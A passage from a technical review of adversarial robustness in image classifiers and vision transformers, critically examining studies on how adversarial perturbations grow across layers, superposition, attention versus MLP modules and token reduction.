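An image exceeds its reference if $A_k > b_k$ for at least one transition. The experiments covered 12 combinations of network and dataset: two ResNets and two VGGs, each tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (two datasets of small images) and ImageNet. On average, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded their reference, compared with 3.6% of harmless variants. The average for attacked images was above 80% in every combination.

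The low figure for harmless variants is partly built in. In any distribution, at most 10% of the values can lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, and the harmless variants themselves supplied the mean and the standard deviation. The 87.5% is the informative number, and it varies with the attack:

| Attack | Images with at least one unusually large growth ratio |
|---|---|
| PGD | 99.9% |
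| FGSM | 93.9% |
| AutoAttack | 79.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 76.4% |

AutoAttack is a stronger test than PGD, yet it left about a fifth of the images within the bound at every transition. The figures cover all generated images, including any on which the attack failed, so they don't show whether an attack can succeed without unusual growth.

A more serious problem is that the result doesn't compare changes of equal size, since a mirrored photograph differs from the original far more than an attacked one does. Suppose mirroring changes pixel values by 0.3 on average (root-mean-square), an attack changes them by 8/255, and both move the final representation by the same amount, a mean squared difference of 1. Measured from input to output with the formula for $A_k$, the growth is about 11 for the mirrored image and about 920 for the attacked one. The attack's growth is about 80 times higher only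 because the attack started smaller. Representations can only move so far apart, so large changes have less room to grow.

Random noise is the fairer comparison, but Yun and colleagues do not say that they matched its size to that of the attacks. They also pool it with crops and flips. If the three kinds of variant have very different growth ratios, pooling them raises the standard deviation and makes the bound harder for the attacks to exceed. The two distortions have opposite effects, and only a bound from noise of the same size as the attacks would show the net effect.

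Yun and colleagues take the largest ratio's average share of 70% of the sum as evidence that adversarial changes grow in a few large jumps. Each ResNet has eight transitions, so equal ratios would give a share of 12.5%. The position of the jump varied a good deal:

| Dataset | Networks | Most frequent position of the largest ratio | Its share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All four | Last step, to the class scores | 63–90% |
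| CIFAR-100 | ResNets | Into the last residual stage | 51–60% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGGs | Into the last convolutional stage | 78–80% |
| ImageNet | ResNets | Into the last residual stage | 71–76% |
| ImageNet | VGGs | First step, from the pixels | 53–78% |

VGG-11 has its largest ratio at the very end on CIFAR-10 and at the very beginning on ImageNet. This may be partly because pixels, features and class scores have different natural scales. A step that multiplies every value by 10 raises $A_k$ a hundredfold for any change, harmful or not. Each transition has its own reference bound, which corrects for this. The 70% share has no such correction, and the paper reports it only for attacks, so the growth of harmless changes might be just as concentrated.

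All twelve combinations involve ResNets and VGGs, so nobody has yet shown that adversarial changes grow in a few jumps in a vision transformer. The result may not carry over, because the steps into the last stage of a ResNet reduce the image's resolution and double the number of channels, and ViT-B/16 has no such boundary between its identical layers. A single transition can also span several layers, so an apparent jump might be steady growth measured at coarse intervals. Yun and colleagues say the pattern depends on the setting.

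Islam and colleagues describe the divergence in layers 3–8 of ViT-B/16 as gradual. This is weak evidence against a sudden jump there, because their measure, cosine similarity, could miss one. If the relative change rose from 1% to 8% in a single layer, cosine similarity would fall only from 0.99995 to about 0.997.

### Noise and attacks inside vision transformers

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) includes a small study of this kind on the 12-layer vision encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32. The study used 10,000 images that the model classified correctly, each with a successful attack at a budget of 0.02, about five grey levels. Random noise left the accuracy at 98%. If the noise was as large as the attacks, the difference between their effects on the output is close to the largest possible.

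To look inside, they used sparse autoencoders with 49,152 features. At one layer at a time, they replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the remaining layers run:

| Input | Accuracy without autoencoder | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Random noise | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |
| Attacked | 0% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |

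The attack remains almost fully effective after the reconstruction. The autoencoders learned their features from ordinary images. If the harmful part of the change had been outside those features, the reconstruction would have removed it and restored the correct label. The harmful part therefore seems to consist largely of ordinary features in unusual amounts.

This reading is safest for layer 11. Some of the autoencoders handle only the class token, and if the replacement at layer 2 changed only that token, the attacked patch tokens would still have carried the disturbance into later layers. At layer 11, 11% of the attacked images recover their label, but the reconstruction also makes 14% of the clean images lose theirs.

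Stevinson and colleagues also plotted, at several layers, how many active features a clean image shares with its attacked version and with its noisy version. They offer the plots as a feasibility check for later work and draw no conclusion about growth with depth.

*Beyond False Stability* (2026) added random noise to images that had already been attacked. In CLIP ViT-L/14, weak noise moved the representation of an attacked image slightly less than that of a clean one, while stronger noise moved it much more than that of a clean one. The stronger noise also restored part of the accuracy on attacked images but lowered accuracy on clean ones. The attack evidently depends on a precise pattern that strong noise breaks up. In a CLIP model trained on attacked images (adversarial training), the added noise gave no meaningful gain.

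How much a random change grows therefore depends on its size and on the image it is added to. A baseline measured with faint noise around clean images could differ considerably from one measured with strong noise around attacked images. Neither study tracks an attack and noise of equal size through all the layers of one vision transformer, so the layer at which their growth starts to differ remains unknown.

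### Features that share dimensions

Why should a network have directions that respond so strongly to the wrong changes? Stevinson and colleagues trace them to superposition. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for the features cannot all be at right angles. Suppose the representation is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction, with length 1. Reading out feature $j$ then gives

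$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. On ordinary images most features are inactive, so the sum stays small. An attacker can change many features slightly, choosing each sign so that every change pushes the readout of feature $j$ in the same direction. If 100 features each overlap with $v_j$ by 0.1 and the attacker changes each of them by 0.1, the readout moves by $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$, as much as fully switching on feature $j$. With random signs, the readout would typically move by 0.1.

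They first tested this on a toy task in which the input consists of $k$ groups of numbers and the label is the group with the largest sum. A linear network had to squeeze the input through $m$ dimensions, fewer than the number of classes. If $W_e$ is the matrix that does this and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the readout directions of two classes, the best $\ell_2$ perturbation for turning class $j$ into class $k$ is

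$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

The formula changes each input in proportion to its overlap with the difference between the two readouts, so two networks of the same rank can need different attacks. For example, suppose classes 1 and 2 have the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. An attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the inputs of class 3 if class 3 lies at $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$, because the two overlaps cancel, but it changes them strongly if class 3 lies at $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$.

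PGD found nearly the same perturbations as the formula. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0.00 for random directions. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no true adversarial example, because every change that altered the prediction also altered the correct answer. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 75.8% for four classes to 11.1% for eight.

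The arrangement of the features also determined whether an attack worked on a second network that differed only in its random starting values. With independent inputs, the two networks arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data made the arrangements nearly the same, 98% transferred. ViT-B/16 and a ResNet may also arrange their features differently, which might explain why attacks hardly transferred between them, but this is a guess.

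For a more realistic test, Stevinson and colleagues trained 12-layer vision transformers on small images and inserted a bottleneck of $m$ dimensions before the classifier. For each attack from a source class $s$ to a target class $t$, they compared the perturbation's first-order effect on each class score with the overlap between that class's vector and $w_t - w_s$. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the effects and the overlaps was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100. An attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse", as expected from the overlaps.

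Part of this correlation is expected because the bottleneck has only two dimensions. To first order, the first list contains the overlap of each class vector with the shift that the attack causes in the bottleneck. The lists therefore agree whenever this shift points along $w_t - w_s$, and two dimensions leave few other directions. If the class vectors spread evenly over the plane, even a shift in a random direction that favours the target over the source would give an average correlation of roughly 0.6 to 0.7. The measured 0.89 is higher than this, but by less than a comparison with 0 suggests.

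A control experiment raises a harder question. Stevinson and colleagues wanted to rule out that a narrow bottleneck simply makes the network worse at everything, so they also tested their CIFAR-10 models on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images:

| Bottleneck dimensions | Clean images | Corrupted images | Attacked images (PGD, 2/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
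| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

They conclude that lost capacity does not cause the vulnerability, since accuracy under attack stays low however wide the bottleneck is. But the same results fit poorly with their own explanation. Removing the overlap between classes eliminated adversarial examples in the toy task, but here it raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 percentage points. Interference at the classifier seems to affect which classes an attack disturbs, while the attack's success seems to come from something else. That could be interference in earlier layers, which have no labelled features and which the experiment did not measure.

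A bottleneck can also arise without anyone inserting one. With stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79. In a large ViT pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, however, the classes were roughly equal distances apart and arranged in a different order in every run. The toy task results would therefore suggest poor transfer between such models.

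Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they allow for other causes. Their account predicts that random changes have little effect, because the interference they cause mostly cancels out, and that attacks follow the overlaps between features. It barely addresses depth, since its formula describes a single linear readout and doesn't specify how a difference at layer 3 becomes a larger one at layer 9.

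### Directions that a layer hardly uses

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* looks at the opposite end of the spectrum, the singular directions that a weight matrix nearly erases. For a weight matrix with right singular vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, in order of decreasing singular value, it measures how much of the tokens $h_1, \dots, h_N$ lies in the last $k$ of them:

$$\Psi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \sum_{j=n-k+1}^{n} \left(\frac{v_j^\top h_i}{\|h_i\|}\right)^2$$

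The experiments used Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, three models that answer questions about images. An existing attack, designed only to make the representations at every block differ from the clean ones, raised this share in the input to the MLP projections for $k = 10$, while the share in the ten strongest directions stayed the same or fell. The attack was not restricted to particular directions, so the paper concludes that attacks naturally tend towards directions in which information fades.

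At first sight this contradicts the idea that attacks exploit stretched directions. But $\Psi_k$ describes the whole attacked token, whereas growth concerns the difference between the attacked and the clean token. The matrix $M$ with singular values 3 and 0.3 shows how both can be true. Let the clean token have length 1 and lie along the first axis, so that its output has length 3, and let an attack rotate the token towards the weak axis without changing its length:

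| Rotation | Length of the difference before $M$ | Length after $M$ | Growth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.5 |

After a rotation of 60°, most of the token lies in the weak direction and the strong part of the output has halved. The difference has still grown, because the loss of strong signal is itself a large change. In this example, the difference shrinks after a small rotation. Erasing a signal could thus make a large disturbance worse, but it does not explain how a tiny one becomes large.

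The paper also tests the idea by adding a reward to the attack's objective for a high share in the weakest directions of selected matrices. It then measures how far the model's description of an image departs from its original description. On Qwen2.5-VL, the new attack lowered one similarity score by up to 19.7% more than the best existing attack. The extra reduction was at most 7.5% on LLaVA-1.5 and 0.8% on Gemma 3. Rewarding the strongest directions instead did only minor damage on Qwen2.5-VL, which is the best evidence that the weak directions matter there.

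The paper's explanation for the ranking of the models is less well supported. It attributes the large effect on Qwen2.5-VL to that model having the highest proportion of nearly erased directions. But the paper reports that the smallest singular value is below 0.001 in 27.7% of LLaVA-1.5's matrices outside attention, compared with 24.9% of Qwen2.5-VL's, even though LLaVA-1.5 was affected less. Gemma 3, at 12.2%, does fit the explanation.

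Without a control for random noise, it is also unclear whether the drift is specific to attacks. In 768 dimensions, a random vector has on average 1.3% of its squared length in any given set of ten directions. If ordinary tokens have less than that in the weakest ten, almost any scrambling would raise the share, so noise that scrambles the tokens as much as an attack does would raise it too.

The two accounts lead to different expectations for a standard ViT. If interference is the main cause, the difference between the clean and attacked runs should lie largely in directions that later readouts use, while the difference caused by equal-sized noise should not. If fading information is the main cause, the attacked tokens should lose strength in the directions that the next matrix uses most. One could measure both on the same images. So far, the evidence for fading comes only from the MLP projections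 of vision-language models, whose MLP design differs from that of ViT-B/16. The attention layers did not show the drift, which the paper tentatively attributes to their more complex transformations.

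## Which parts of a transformer layer pass the change on?

Attention and the MLP can both make a change grow, and the experiments so far don't settle which of them does more in a trained vision transformer. Since each module adds its output to the residual stream, the difference between the clean and the attacked run after a layer is a plain sum:

$$\delta_{\ell+1} = \delta_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

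Here $a_\ell$ is the difference between the two runs' attention outputs, and $m_\ell$ is the corresponding difference for the MLP. The sum is exact for changes of any size.

The residual connection passes the perturbation $\delta_\ell$ on unchanged. Only attention can carry it from one token to another, while the MLP can alter its size or direction within each token.

Adversarial patches rely more on attention to spread their effect than ordinary perturbations do. An ordinary perturbation already covers every image patch, so attention only has to carry it into the class token. An adversarial patch changes one small region, with no limit on the size of the change, and depends on attention to affect the rest. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) describes adversarial patches that make all tokens attend to a single token that the attacker controls. Adversarial patches covering 0.5% of the image,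 about the area of one of ViT-B/16's 196 image patches, could cut a ViT's accuracy on ImageNet to 0%.

*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) found that an adversarial patch misleads attention only when it lines up with the model's patch grid. Shifting it by one pixel destroyed the effect. Dividing the attention scores by a temperature, which spreads attention more evenly, made the model more robust and rarely lowered its accuracy on clean images. This is fairly direct evidence that attention passes the change on, but only for patch attacks.

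### Replacing attention with convolution

To test attention's role, Wang and Ruan replaced self-attention with a one-dimensional convolution, which mixes each token only with its neighbours in the sequence of patches. They trained both kinds of model from scratch on CIFAR-10. Their smallest models had tokens of 128 entries, few enough to compute the largest singular value of each layer's Jacobian exactly. The last column shows this value, averaged over layers and 500 images.

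| Model | Layers | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, 1 head | 4 | 81.9% | 39.7% | 3.1% | 10.5 |
| Attention, 4 heads | 4 | 82.0% | 40.7% | 3.9% | 18.2 |
| Convolution, 1 kernel | 4 | 84.9% | 49.2% | 8.3% | 9.3 |
| Convolution, 4 kernels | 4 | 85.2% | 49.2% | 3.6% | 9.2 |
| Attention, 1 head | 8 | 83.6% | 44.2% | 4.0% | 7.2 |
| Attention, 4 heads | 8 | 83.4% | 46.3% | 4.8% | 10.0 |
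| Convolution, 1 kernel | 8 | 86.0% | 51.4% | 7.6% | 6.4 |
| Convolution, 4 kernels | 8 | 86.0% | 51.5% | 6.5% | 6.7 |

The convolutional models did better than the attention models under PGD, only partly because their clean accuracy was higher. With four layers, they kept about 58% of their clean accuracy, compared with 48–50% for the attention models. With eight layers, they kept 60%, compared with 53–56%.

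Wang and Ruan cite the singular values as support for their differential-equation bound, since the most robust models had the lowest ones. The pattern doesn't hold among the attention models. Going from one head to four raised the average singular value at both depths, but accuracy under PGD also rose slightly.

Larger models, with tokens of 512 entries, gave a different picture. These are the medium-sized ones, with an upper estimate in place of the exact singular value:

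| Models | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps ($\ell_\infty$) | Carlini-Wagner | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, smaller patches (2 models) | 41.5% | 26–27% | 4.9–5.3% | 236–294 |
| Convolution, smaller patches (4 models) | 34–36% | 19–21% | 5.1–9.3% | 93–132 |
| Attention, 32-pixel patches (1 model) | 47.8% | 35.6% | 10.3% | 139 |
| Convolution, 32-pixel patches (1 model) | 41.6% | 30.3% | 15.2% | 79 |

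Wang and Ruan state in their abstract that attention helps against weak attacks such as FGSM and hurts against stronger ones such as PGD. But in these medium-sized models, attention also helped against PGD, and Carlini-Wagner was the only attack against which convolution usually did better. In the body of the paper, they class seven-step PGD as a weak attack, so the only evidence for their claim about PGD is the 20-step result in the smallest models. They ran the 20-step attack only on the smallest models and the seven-step attack only on the larger ones, so the results can't show whether the number of steps or the size of the model reversed the ranking of attention and convolution.

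The number of steps also limits how far the attack can move an image. In the $\ell_2$ version, each step is 0.2 long and the budget is 2, so seven steps can move an image at most 1.4 from where the attack starts, while 20 steps can use the whole budget. Running both attacks on the same models at full budget would have been a much better test.

The upper estimate is doubtful too. It is $\sqrt{\|J\|_1\|J\|_\infty}$, the geometric mean of the largest column sum and the largest row sum of absolute entries. For a matrix with at most $k$ nonzero entries in any row or column, this estimate can be up to $\sqrt k$ times the true norm. Wang and Ruan count 65,536 rows and columns in the Jacobian. Attention can make every entry nonzero, so its estimate can be up to 256 times the true norm. A convolution that spans three tokens has at most 1,536 nonzero entries per row, so its estimate can be up to about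 39 times the true norm. The convolutional models could therefore have lower estimates even if their true norms were the same.

Larger patches made both the attention and the convolution models more robust. Larger patches give an image fewer tokens, and Castin and colleagues proved that the most that attention can amplify a change grows with the number of tokens. However, this probably doesn't explain the result, because convolution has no such dependence and the convolution models gained just as much robustness.

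A more basic problem with the design is that swapping the module changes what the network learns. A three-token convolution moves information by one position per layer, so after eight layers a patch has affected at most eight positions on either side. If a row holds 14 patches, that is too few to reach the patch directly below. The convolutional models also average all their tokens for the final prediction, because a class token would have received information only from its neighbours. Since the convolutional and attention models are different classifiers, a difference in their robustness is weak evidence of how attention affects a perturbation in a model trained with attention.

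### The first and last layers

Wang and Ruan also claim that the first and last layers matter most for robustness. Their evidence is that, in all of the smallest models, the distribution of each layer's largest singular value was clearly higher in the first and last layers than in the layers between them.

A high value shows only that a layer could greatly amplify some change, and Wang and Ruan did not alter or repair either layer to find out whether it does so under attack. In their four-layer models, the first and last layers are half of the network. They studied only small and moderate models without pre-training, partly because the Jacobians of larger ones are hard to compute. These results are weak grounds for extending the claim to layers 0 and 11 of ViT-B/16.

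### Does concentrated attention make attacks easier?

Other work attributes the damage from perturbations to how attention is distributed. *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) presents a vision transformer that scores every patch of an image to find defects in industrial products and lesions in medical scans. The paper defines the attention degree as the average number of tokens that each output token attends to. When brain scans were sorted into five groups by attention degree, PGD did less damage in the groups with a higher degree, both with and without adversarial training. This is a correlation across images, though, and scans with a high attention degree may be easier for some other reason, such as tumour size.

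They also offer a derivation. Let the columns of $X$ be the tokens entering the first attention layer, and let each column of $S$ hold the attention weights of one output token. The attacker wants to change the layer's output by $R$. If $\hat X$ is the attacked input, $\Delta S$ the resulting shift in the weights and $W_v$ the value matrix, the required change is

$$X - \hat X = W_v^+\,(R + W_v \hat X\,\Delta S)\,S^+$$

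where $^+$ marks a pseudo-inverse. Averaging over tokens weakens a change, and $S^+$ has to undo this. If every token attends only to itself, there is nothing to undo, so Nafez and colleagues conclude that such a layer is easier to attack.

A case with two tokens shows where the argument breaks down. Suppose each token gives itself a weight of 0.75 and the other 0.25, the value matrix changes nothing, and the weights stay fixed:

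| Wanted change in the two outputs | Input change needed, attention only | Input change needed, with the residual connection |
|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | +2 and −2 | +0.67 and −0.67 |
| +1 and +1 | +1 and +1 | +0.5 and +0.5 |

Opposite changes partly cancel in the average, so the attacker has to double them. An attacker who is free to choose will use equal changes, which pass through at full strength, so the averaging offers no protection. The derivation gives an upper limit on the change an attacker needs, but a claim of robustness requires a lower limit.

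The last column weakens the argument further. In a real layer, the residual connection adds the input change directly to the output, and even opposite changes no longer make the attack harder. The derivation leaves out this connection, the MLP and the normalisation. It also treats $\Delta S$ as known, although $\Delta S$ depends on the change being solved for. The derivation concerns the first attention layer, whereas the measured attention degree comes from an extra attention module that Nafez and colleagues placed on top of the transformer. It therefore does not carry over to a deep model, and the case for spreading attention has to rest on experiments.

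Those experiments are reasonably good. Nafez and colleagues added a training penalty that raises the attention degree, and also tried BigBird, a sparse form of attention that lowers it. The figures below are for locating defects under a 1,000-step PGD attack at 8/255. Each is the chance that a defective spot scores higher than a normal one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Training | MVTec AD | VisA | BTAD | BraTS2021 |
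|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, no penalty | 65.3% | 72.1% | 59.7% | 83.4% |
| Adversarial, with penalty | 73.8% | 85.2% | 73.0% | 94.5% |
| Adversarial, sparse attention, no penalty | 53.1% | 59.8% | 51.4% | 68.5% |
| Adversarial, sparse attention, with penalty | 64.7% | 73.6% | 62.2% | 78.9% |
| Ordinary, with penalty | 12.5% | 8.1% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

The penalty helped on all four datasets, and sparse attention hurt on all four. But the penalty gives almost no protection by itself (last row). Spreading attention seems to help a model that has already learned from attacked images. This is a much weaker finding than the claim that concentrated attention makes a transformer vulnerable.

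Yudin and colleagues would dispute part of that claim anyway. By their bound, attention weights are steady at both extremes, evenly spread or resting on one token, so a token with an attention degree of one can be steadier than a token with a degree of two. They tested a training penalty that pushes attention towards either extreme, using a ViT-B on CIFAR-100:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
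|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Penalty towards either extreme | 88.8% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| Penalty towards spreading over at least ten tokens | 91.1% | 15.5% | 2.5% |

The first penalty produced the larger gain, but it also had ten times the weight in training, so the comparison doesn't show that concentrated attention is harmless. Both gains are small. AutoAttack still fools the model on nearly every image, so most of the model's vulnerability must come from something these penalties don't control.

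Part of the disagreement comes from two different meanings of "concentrated". In the derivation by Nafez and colleagues, each token attends to itself. *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (2023) reports that in trained vision transformers, most tokens attend to the same few others, and that adding Gaussian noise may replace that set entirely. The second kind of concentration looks more dangerous, because a change in a shared token spreads to all the outputs.

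### The case against the MLP

Islam and colleagues found that in ViT-B/16, the MLP outputs diverge earliest, in the middle layers, while the attention outputs diverge mainly in layers 9–11. They conclude that the MLPs are the most susceptible modules. Lemarchant and colleagues' results for ViT-S/16 support this conclusion, since the attacks changed the MLP outputs but barely changed the attention heads' outputs.

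A module's output can diverge because of a change that began in an earlier module. The MLP reads the residual stream after attention has added to it, so its input includes any disturbance from attention. Attention also averages over many tokens, which partly cancels unrelated changes, while the MLP does no such averaging. The MLP's output could therefore diverge first even if the MLP amplifies changes no more than attention does.

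The mathematics of the worst case points at attention instead. *CertViT* (2023) attributes the high Lipschitz constants of transformers to self-attention, and bounds an MLP layer by 1.12 times the spectral norm of its weight matrix. For the two matrices of a standard MLP, the Jacobian is

$$J = W_2\,D\,W_1$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of the nonlinear function at each hidden unit. For GELU, the function that vision transformers normally use, the slope never exceeds about 1.13. So the nonlinearity can hardly lengthen a change, and any strong amplification has to come from the weights. Attention without a limit on its inputs has no finite bound at all. But a higher ceiling for attention is compatible with the MLP doing most of the work on real images.

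### Restoring one module at a time

Because $\delta_{\ell+1}$ is an exact sum, stored activations from a clean and an attacked run would be enough to measure how much each term contributes along the direction of $\delta_{\ell+1}$. Suppose the residual connection carries a difference of length 3, the MLP adds 1 in the same direction, and attention adds 1 at right angles. The new difference then has a squared length of $4^2 + 1^2 = 17$. The MLP accounts for 4/17 of it, or 24%, and attention for 1/17, or 6%, although both added a difference of the same length. Cosine similarities between module outputs do not measure these shares.

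Tallying each module's contribution to the perturbation still attributes to the MLP disturbances that it inherited from earlier modules. Activation patching can get closer to the cause, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives practical advice on the method. For ViT-B/16, the test would run the model on the attacked image, replace the output of one of the 24 attention and MLP modules with its clean output, and measure how far the correct class's score recovers. Repeating this for every module would give one curve over depth for attention and another for the MLP. Restoring only the attention weights to their clean values would then separate shifts in attention from changes in the content that attention carries.

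The patch tokens and the class token need to be analyzed separately. A late attention module writes directly to the class token, so restoring the module's clean output may correct the label even if the damage arose much earlier, in the patch tokens. Repeating the tests with random noise of equal size would show which modules respond specifically to attacks.

No published study appears to have patched attention and MLP blocks separately for adversarial images. Huang and Chang patched whole token activations on counting tasks. The causal tracing in X-Edit restores only MLP activations after adding random noise, so it doesn't compare MLPs with attention. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) patches attention and MLP blocks separately, but to locate where models fail to combine text and image. In the models that generate text, it traced these failures to cross-attention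 in the middle and late layers. The paper also notes that most patching studies concern language models.

Some defences against attacked inputs come close to addressing this question. *SPIRIT* (2025) uses activation patching to defend speech models against jailbreaks, and describes this use as little explored. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) looks for a sparse-autoencoder feature that becomes active when an adversarial patch is in view of a robot-control model, and weakens that feature once it detects an attack. Islam and colleagues' defence dampens selected neurons across whole layers, and they leave targeting specific blocks within a layer to future work.

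## At which depth does a disturbance do the most damage?

The most damaging depth depends on what counts as damage. In ViT-B/16, Islam and colleagues found the largest differences between clean and attacked representations in the last three layers. But when researchers disturb a single layer of a similar model, the output changes most if that layer is near the start. In vision-language models, attacks that alter the pixels to target a chosen layer's representation have worked best when aimed at the middle layers. These findings come from different models and kinds of disturbance, and most of them are compatible.

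### Why late differences and early damage go together

Suppose an attack changes the token vectors by 1% before layer 0, and each layer then multiplies the difference by 1.2 while the clean vectors keep their length.

| Position in the network | Difference caused by the attack | Growth still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 0 | 1.0% | 8.9-fold |
| Before layer 4 | 2.1% | 4.3-fold |
| Before layer 8 | 4.3% | 2.1-fold |
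| After layer 11 | 8.9% | None |

The middle column is the divergence profile, which peaks at the end. The last column shows how much the remaining layers would enlarge a new disturbance in the same direction, and it peaks at the start. Yet all twelve layers are equally sensitive, so neither a late peak in the divergence profile nor greater growth of early disturbances is enough to identify a weak layer. Wang and Ruan base their claim that the first and last layers matter most on a different quantity, the most that each layer could stretch a change by itself.

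An attacker can change only the pixels, so targeting layer 6, for example, means searching for a pixel change that moves the representation at layer 6 as far as possible. How well this works depends on how far pixel changes can move that representation and how strongly the rest of the system responds.

### Removing tokens at one layer

The most detailed measurements of disturbances at single layers come from research on token reduction, which drops or merges patch tokens partway through a vision transformer so that later layers have less to compute. In *Later Is Better*, Cha, Yoon and Lee asked at which layers this does the least harm. Their main model was DeiT-S, which has 12 layers, like ViT-B/16, but only 384 entries per token.

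They removed 16 tokens at layer $\ell$ and none anywhere else. If $f(x)$ stands for the class scores of the intact model and $f^{(\ell)}(x)$ for the scores after the removal, the distortion is

$$D_\ell = \text{average over images of } \frac{\|f^{(\ell)}(x) - f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

They measured it on 1,024 images with five reduction methods and four kinds of image corruption (noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression). In all 20 combinations, the average distortion from removing tokens in layers 0–3 was more than six times the average for layers 8–11:

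| Method | How it reduces tokens | Early distortion divided by late distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | Groups tokens into clusters | 22–38 |
| ToMe | Merges similar pairs | 21–35 |
| EViT | Drops tokens that the class token attends to least | 11–16 |
| ATS | Samples the tokens to keep | 9–11 |
| PiToMe | Merges tokens step by step | 7–14 |

Including layer 11 in the late average makes these ratios somewhat larger, because removing patch tokens there has almost no effect. ToMe, for example, merges tokens after a layer's attention module, and by that point in layer 11 the class token has already attended to the patch tokens for the last time. Without layer 11, every ratio would be about a quarter lower, but the smallest would still be about 5.

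For ToMe, it is possible to calculate the distortion at each layer from the published figures, which give the distortion per unit of compute saved:

| Layer at which ToMe merges tokens | Change in class scores, clean images | Change in class scores, noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 30% |
| 1 | 13% | 20% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 2% | 3% |
| 7 | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 11 | 0% | 0% |

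Most of the decline happens in the first four layers. In a separate test on 300 noisy images, merging tokens at layer 0 changed 29% of the predictions. Merging them at layer 9 moved no class score by more than 0.076, compared with up to 5.5 at layer 0.

However, removing the same number of tokens at different depths can cause disturbances of different sizes. ToMe merges similar tokens, and merging two nearly identical tokens loses very little information. If patch tokens become more alike with depth, a late merge causes a smaller initial disturbance. The distortion therefore depends on both the size of the initial disturbance and the network's response to it.

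### Adding noise at one layer

To measure the response separately, Cha and colleagues added random noise of a fixed relative size. After layer $\ell$, they changed every patch token by 10% of its length in a random direction and left the class token alone. They then compared the class token just before the classifier, $\tilde z$, with its value in the undisturbed run, $z$:

$$A_\ell = \frac{1}{0.1} \times \text{average of } \frac{\|\tilde z - z\|}{\|z\|}$$

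They call this the amplification. It is a form of downstream gain.

| Images | Average gain, noise after layers 0–3 | Average gain, noise after layers 8–11 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Fog | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Blur | 0.74 | 0.20 |

Noise in early layers changes the output more than noise in late layers in every row. All the gains are below 1, however, so random noise shrinks in relative terms on its way to the output. On clean images, for example, 10% noise in the patch tokens in early layers changes the final class token by about 6%.

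A gain below 1 doesn't show that the layers shrink disturbances in general, because the noise is added to the patch tokens but the gain is measured at the class token. Only attention can carry noise between tokens, and its averaging can cancel most of the noise that is independent across patches. The gain could therefore be below 1 even if the disturbance in the patch tokens grew at every layer. An attacker can also choose changes that add up across patches, which averaging would not weaken.

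Cha and colleagues explain the decline with depth by the product of the remaining layers' Jacobians. Noise added after layer 3 passes through the Jacobians of layers 4 to 11, while noise added after layer 9 passes through only those of layers 10 and 11. The gain is therefore smaller when noise is added later, as long as the remaining layers don't shrink disturbances on average.

Late noise could also do less damage simply because it has fewer chances to reach the class token, even if noise never grows. Suppose noise in the patch tokens keeps its size at every layer, and each later attention module adds a difference 5% as large to the class token, always in the same direction. Noise added after layer 0 still has 11 attention modules ahead of it, so its gain is 0.55, while noise added after layer 10 has only one, so its gain is 0.05. This is plausible for a real model, since Bhojanapalli and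 colleagues found that the later layers of a ViT mainly gather information in the class token. After layer 11 no attention modules remain, so the gain is exactly zero. Without layer 11, the late average for clean images would be 0.33 instead of 0.25.

The gain also explains only part of the harm from removing tokens early. On clean images, the early gain is 2.4 times the late gain, but the early distortion from ToMe is about 25 times the late distortion. Most of that difference must have another cause, and the obvious candidate is that removals in later layers cause smaller initial disturbances. One could check this by measuring how far each removal moves the representation at the layer where it happens.

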